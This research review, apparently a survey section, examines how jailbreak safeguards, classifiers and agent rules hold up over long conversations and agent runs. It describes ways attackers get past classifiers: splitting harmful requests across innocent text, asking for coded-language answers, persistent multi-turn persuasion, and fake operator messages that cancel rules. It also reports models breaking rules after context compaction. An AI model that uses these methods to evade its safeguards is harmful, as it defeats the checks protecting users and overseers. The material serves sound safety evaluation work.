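Checking text in chunks can miss a request that is harmful only when its parts are put together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's earlier system, which judged the prompt and the answer separately. Some scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt.

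Disguises of this kind can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another, a jailbreak tax (relative loss of accuracy) of 56% and 34%.

Anthropic's newer classifier judges the answer as the model writes it, together with the whole conversation. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. At the earlier rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so that difference alone could be due to chance. A two-stage version that uses less compute had 5 in 569,000, which makes the improvement more convincing.

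The final version, which adds probes, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the counts combine long and short prompts. A classifier that judges a whole conversation is again exposed to dilution, so it might still need a separate check on chunks of the conversation.

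### Legitimate prompts with many examples

A moderation team might put 200 correctly labeled abusive messages in a prompt to show a model how to classify new ones. Chunked detection would probably block this prompt, because a single unsafe-looking chunk is enough to trigger it. *LongGuard*'s many-shot test doesn't measure how often harmless prompts like this are blocked, because all 320 of its prompts were attacks.

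False alarms are also a problem in technical subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's original system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. If a chunked check had the same 26% error rate on each question, and the errors were independent, a prompt with ten such questions as examples would have about a 95% chance of triggering a false alarm.

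Warnings might also interfere with learning from legitimate examples. A reminder not to be tricked by the prompt could make a model less likely to copy an unusual format or labeling rule. Researchers could test this by giving a model harmless tasks with hundreds of examples and comparing its accuracy with and without the warnings.

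## Long conversations and long agent runs in current models

In most tests from 2026, a model that refuses a harmful request at the start of a real conversation becomes easier to persuade as its refusals add up. On the Bayesian account, it should become harder to persuade if its own replies act as examples in the same way that planted replies do.

### Conversations of up to 101 messages

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had each of three open models talk to a copy of itself playing a user who persistently pursued one harmful goal. The user opened by asking for either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a guardrail classifier, labeled every reply as safe or unsafe.

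Depth counts the messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. In the short test, each side wrote two alternative messages at each of its turns up to depth 11, which produced a tree of 2,048 conversations. The test used ten trees for each model and request. A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so the long test used 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

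| Model | Request | Safe first replies | Safe replies at depth 11 | Safe replies at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The paper also plots a single tree for Llama and the medical request, in which the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by depth 11. In every row of the table, the decline was much faster at first. Llama lost 57 points on the medical request over the first five replies and another 21 over the next 45.

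The study covers only two requests, and ten trees contain only 20 first replies for each model and request. A true failure rate of up to about 14% could still produce 20 safe replies out of 20. The judge could also err in either direction. Guardrail classifiers miss more harmful text in long inputs, which would make the later replies look safer than they were, but a judge reading a conversation full of harmful requests might label a harmless reply unsafe.

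Other benchmarks found declines within a few turns. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first reply to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a simulated child as the user and found that answers often got worse with follow-up questions, even from models that did well on single questions. A general drop in ability over several turns may contribute to such declines. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites earlier research in which models did 39% worse on average when the instructions for a task arrived over several turns.

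### More turns or more attempts

A long conversation also gives a user more chances to get an unsafe reply. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 26% after six replies and 93% after 51, even though the model's refusals have not weakened. If a study reports only whether a conversation ever went wrong, readers can't distinguish the effect of extra attempts from that of weaker refusals.

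Salmani and Lewis avoid this by reporting the share of safe replies at each depth, which would stay flat if the chance of an unsafe reply were fixed. But the share could also fall steadily without any change in the model's resistance before its first failure. This would happen if the model had the same chance of failing at every reply until its first failure, and kept failing after that.

On the medical request, Llama's share of safe replies fell from 100% to 43% over five replies, which implies a failure chance of about 16% per reply. If that rate had held, almost no conversation would still have been safe at the fifty-first reply, but 22% of the replies were. Either some conversations must have been harder to break than others, or the model sometimes went back to refusing.

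The better measure is how often a model fails at a given turn, among conversations with no earlier failure. *TAF-MED* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate this rate. It tested several models on 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves without a doctor. The last column of the table gives the rate, calculated from the study's counts, and leaves out 31 conversations whose first reply was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

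| Turn | Unsafe replies | First failures among conversations still safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 16.6% |

Overall, 71.6% of the conversations contained an unsafe reply. Three independent attempts at the first turn's rate would produce an unsafe reply in 60% of conversations, so extra attempts could explain most, but not all, of the increase over the first-turn rate.

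A conversation that stayed safe through the second turn was fairly likely to stay safe through the third, so the models did not weaken steadily either. The sharp rise at the second turn may come from what the user said, which mattered more than the number of turns. When the follow-up compared the user with other people, 79.9% of conversations that had started safely turned unsafe, against 21.5% when it asked about obtaining a medicine.

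### The model's own replies as examples

*TAF-MED* gives some evidence that one concession leads to more. Only 495 of the 2,521 unsafe second replies were followed by a safe third reply, while five in six conversations with no failure in the first two turns also had none in the third. But some models fail more often than others, and some questions draw more unsafe replies, which would produce the same pattern even if earlier replies had no effect on later ones.

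In Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, the model's replies also kept getting less safe after about depth 30 to 40, even though Llama Guard labeled half or more of the simulated user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation. They think earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies in the context may have influenced later replies. They also warn that a message can look harmless to a classifier and still pursue the harmful goal. They do not claim that length or accumulated context alone caused the decline, because turn count, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together.

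The speed of the decline suggests that in-context learning is not the only cause. Claude 2.0 complied with at most 2% of malicious requests after eight planted examples. The models in the 2026 study gave unsafe replies 39% to 62% of the time by their sixth reply, when their context held at most five earlier replies, many of them refusals. The 2026 models are small and the two studies used different judges, but a user who adapts to each answer and keeps asking probably also contributes to the decline.

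An experiment could separate these causes by sending the same final request, word for word, after different histories:

| What comes before the request | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in many separate conversations | The effect of extra attempts |
| Harmless exchanges | The effect of length |
| The model's own refusals of the same request | The effect of persistence |
| The model's own harmful replies | Whether its own history acts as examples |
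| Harmful replies from another model, equally long | Whether it matters who wrote them |

If extra turns only provide extra attempts, the model should comply equally often in every row. If the model's own replies act like planted examples, the last two rows should have similar compliance rates, both higher than the rest. Lampinen and colleagues found from Gemma's activations that it adapted to a conversation written by a different model, so it may matter little who wrote the replies.

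### Rules that fade during an agent run

Companies that use AI agents often give them rules in the context, such as a ban on sharing passwords. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents still follow such rules later in a long task. The agent investigated a simulated software fault under eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. All eight concerned formatting, so a program could check them without a judge model.

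In each run, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and Gamage scored only that reply, so a longer run did not give the model more chances to fail. The study covers 12 models and 4,416 runs, with results for each separate rule on four models. The table shows how often those four models followed four of the rules, and nearly every figure is based on 30 runs.

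| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 → 25 | No code blocks, turn 5 → 25 | Incident number, turn 5 → 25 | Set phrase at the end, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

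Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Mistral's results fit this best, but most of the effect comes from the rule against bullet points, which chat models have a strong habit of using. At turn 25, all four models still followed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person at least 93% of the time. Qwen often broke a requirement from the start, and Nemotron got better at following two requirements.

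The other eight models have only a combined score, the share of runs in which the final reply broke any rule. That share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in nearly every run from turn 5 onward, so its score could hardly get worse.

Some runs also included descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens. This raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 on Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then replaced these with neutral descriptions of similar length, which reproduced 38% of the effect on Gemini and none of it on Llama. On these two models, the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

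The model's own replies could explain why requirements last longer than prohibitions. A reply that includes the incident number is an example of following the rule, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show that a rule exists. Violations may spread the same way, because a bulleted list at turn 10 is still in the context at turn 16. Gamage prefers the explanation that rules get less attention as other text accumulates, but accepts that the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Qwen's failure to repeat the set phrase is evidence against a simple version of the first explanation, since the phrase is as visible in earlier replies as the incident number.

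In the abstract, Gamage describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but in the experiment the model read them from a policy file in its second turn. Post-training teaches models to give more authority to system prompts than to files, so rules in an actual system prompt might last longer. It is also untested whether a rule against revealing passwords decays like a rule about bullet points.

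Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance with the bullet-point rule falls below half, which happened after about 7 turns on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. Gamage claims in the abstract that repeating the rules restores compliance, but the paper describes no trial of this.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

Agents on long tasks also compact their context by replacing older messages with a short summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules that appeared in the summarized messages. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did ordinary work, and then received a request that would violate the rule. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

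With the whole history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. When they were given no rule, the rate of the same behavior was 47%. A judge model checked the summaries for five of the models, including some from runs where an attacker tried to interfere. The agents broke the rule in 38% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and in none of the cases where the summary kept it.

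Chen also tested the effect of deleting the rule separately from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 followed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and never when he put it back. This is strong evidence that deletion caused the violations, but 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out an effect of length in the contexts that agents now work with.

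The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. On three models, compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact. It raised them by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

Company-specific rules were affected most, with an average rise of 50 points. The average rise was 6 points for actions that models already tend to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's personal data. Refusals learned in post-training are in the model's weights, so a summary can't delete them.

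Chen's fix, called pinning, copies the rules back into the context after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero on all seven models using about 47 extra tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. When the context included a recent fake operator message canceling the rules, violations rose to 17%, or 10% with a stronger label on the pinned text.

### OpenAI's statements about long conversations

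In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said that ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

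The post referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In the news that week was a wrongful-death lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, which alleges that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI's statement describes a general weakness and gives no figures on how often it occurs or at what conversation length.

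The following week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further training to recognize warning signs that build up during a conversation. OpenAI also added safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the model uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Unlike the summaries in Chen's tests, these are meant to keep safety information in the context.

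OpenAI reports that, in its internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### What system cards of 2026 report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes conversations in which another Claude model plays a user with a persona, goals and tactics written by policy experts. A conversation passes only if Opus 5 behaves appropriately throughout. The results exclude the effect of additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time probes.

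| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Single requests, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns doesn't measure a decline, because the tests use different prompts and standards and a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 99.28% chance of being appropriate, the pass rate would fall to 69% after about 51 replies. The test description doesn't state the number of turns. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from Anthropic's system prompt, which the Claude.ai version includes. The API version has no system prompt.

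More context sometimes made Opus 5 safer. When a user asked for research on how abusers groom children, the model at first treated the request as well-meant and gave more detail than Anthropic thought wise, but it refused once later turns made the user's bad intent clearer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In its multi-turn test, automated attackers adjust their approach after each answer. OpenAI did not use these attackers in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more convincing. The score for n attempts is the probability that the model avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that always resists 99% of attacks would score about 90% for 10 attempts and 37% for 100, even though its resistance never weakens. The score therefore measures how well a model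 withstands repeated attempts more than whether its safety behavior degrades as a conversation gets longer.

The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists a long-context section under capabilities but no long-context or many-shot test under safety. The Astra card's jailbreak section describes a fixed set of attacks and the multi-turn test, neither of which varies the context length or the number of planted examples. The published results therefore don't show whether either model's refusals would hold after several hundred planted examples or several hundred thousand tokens.
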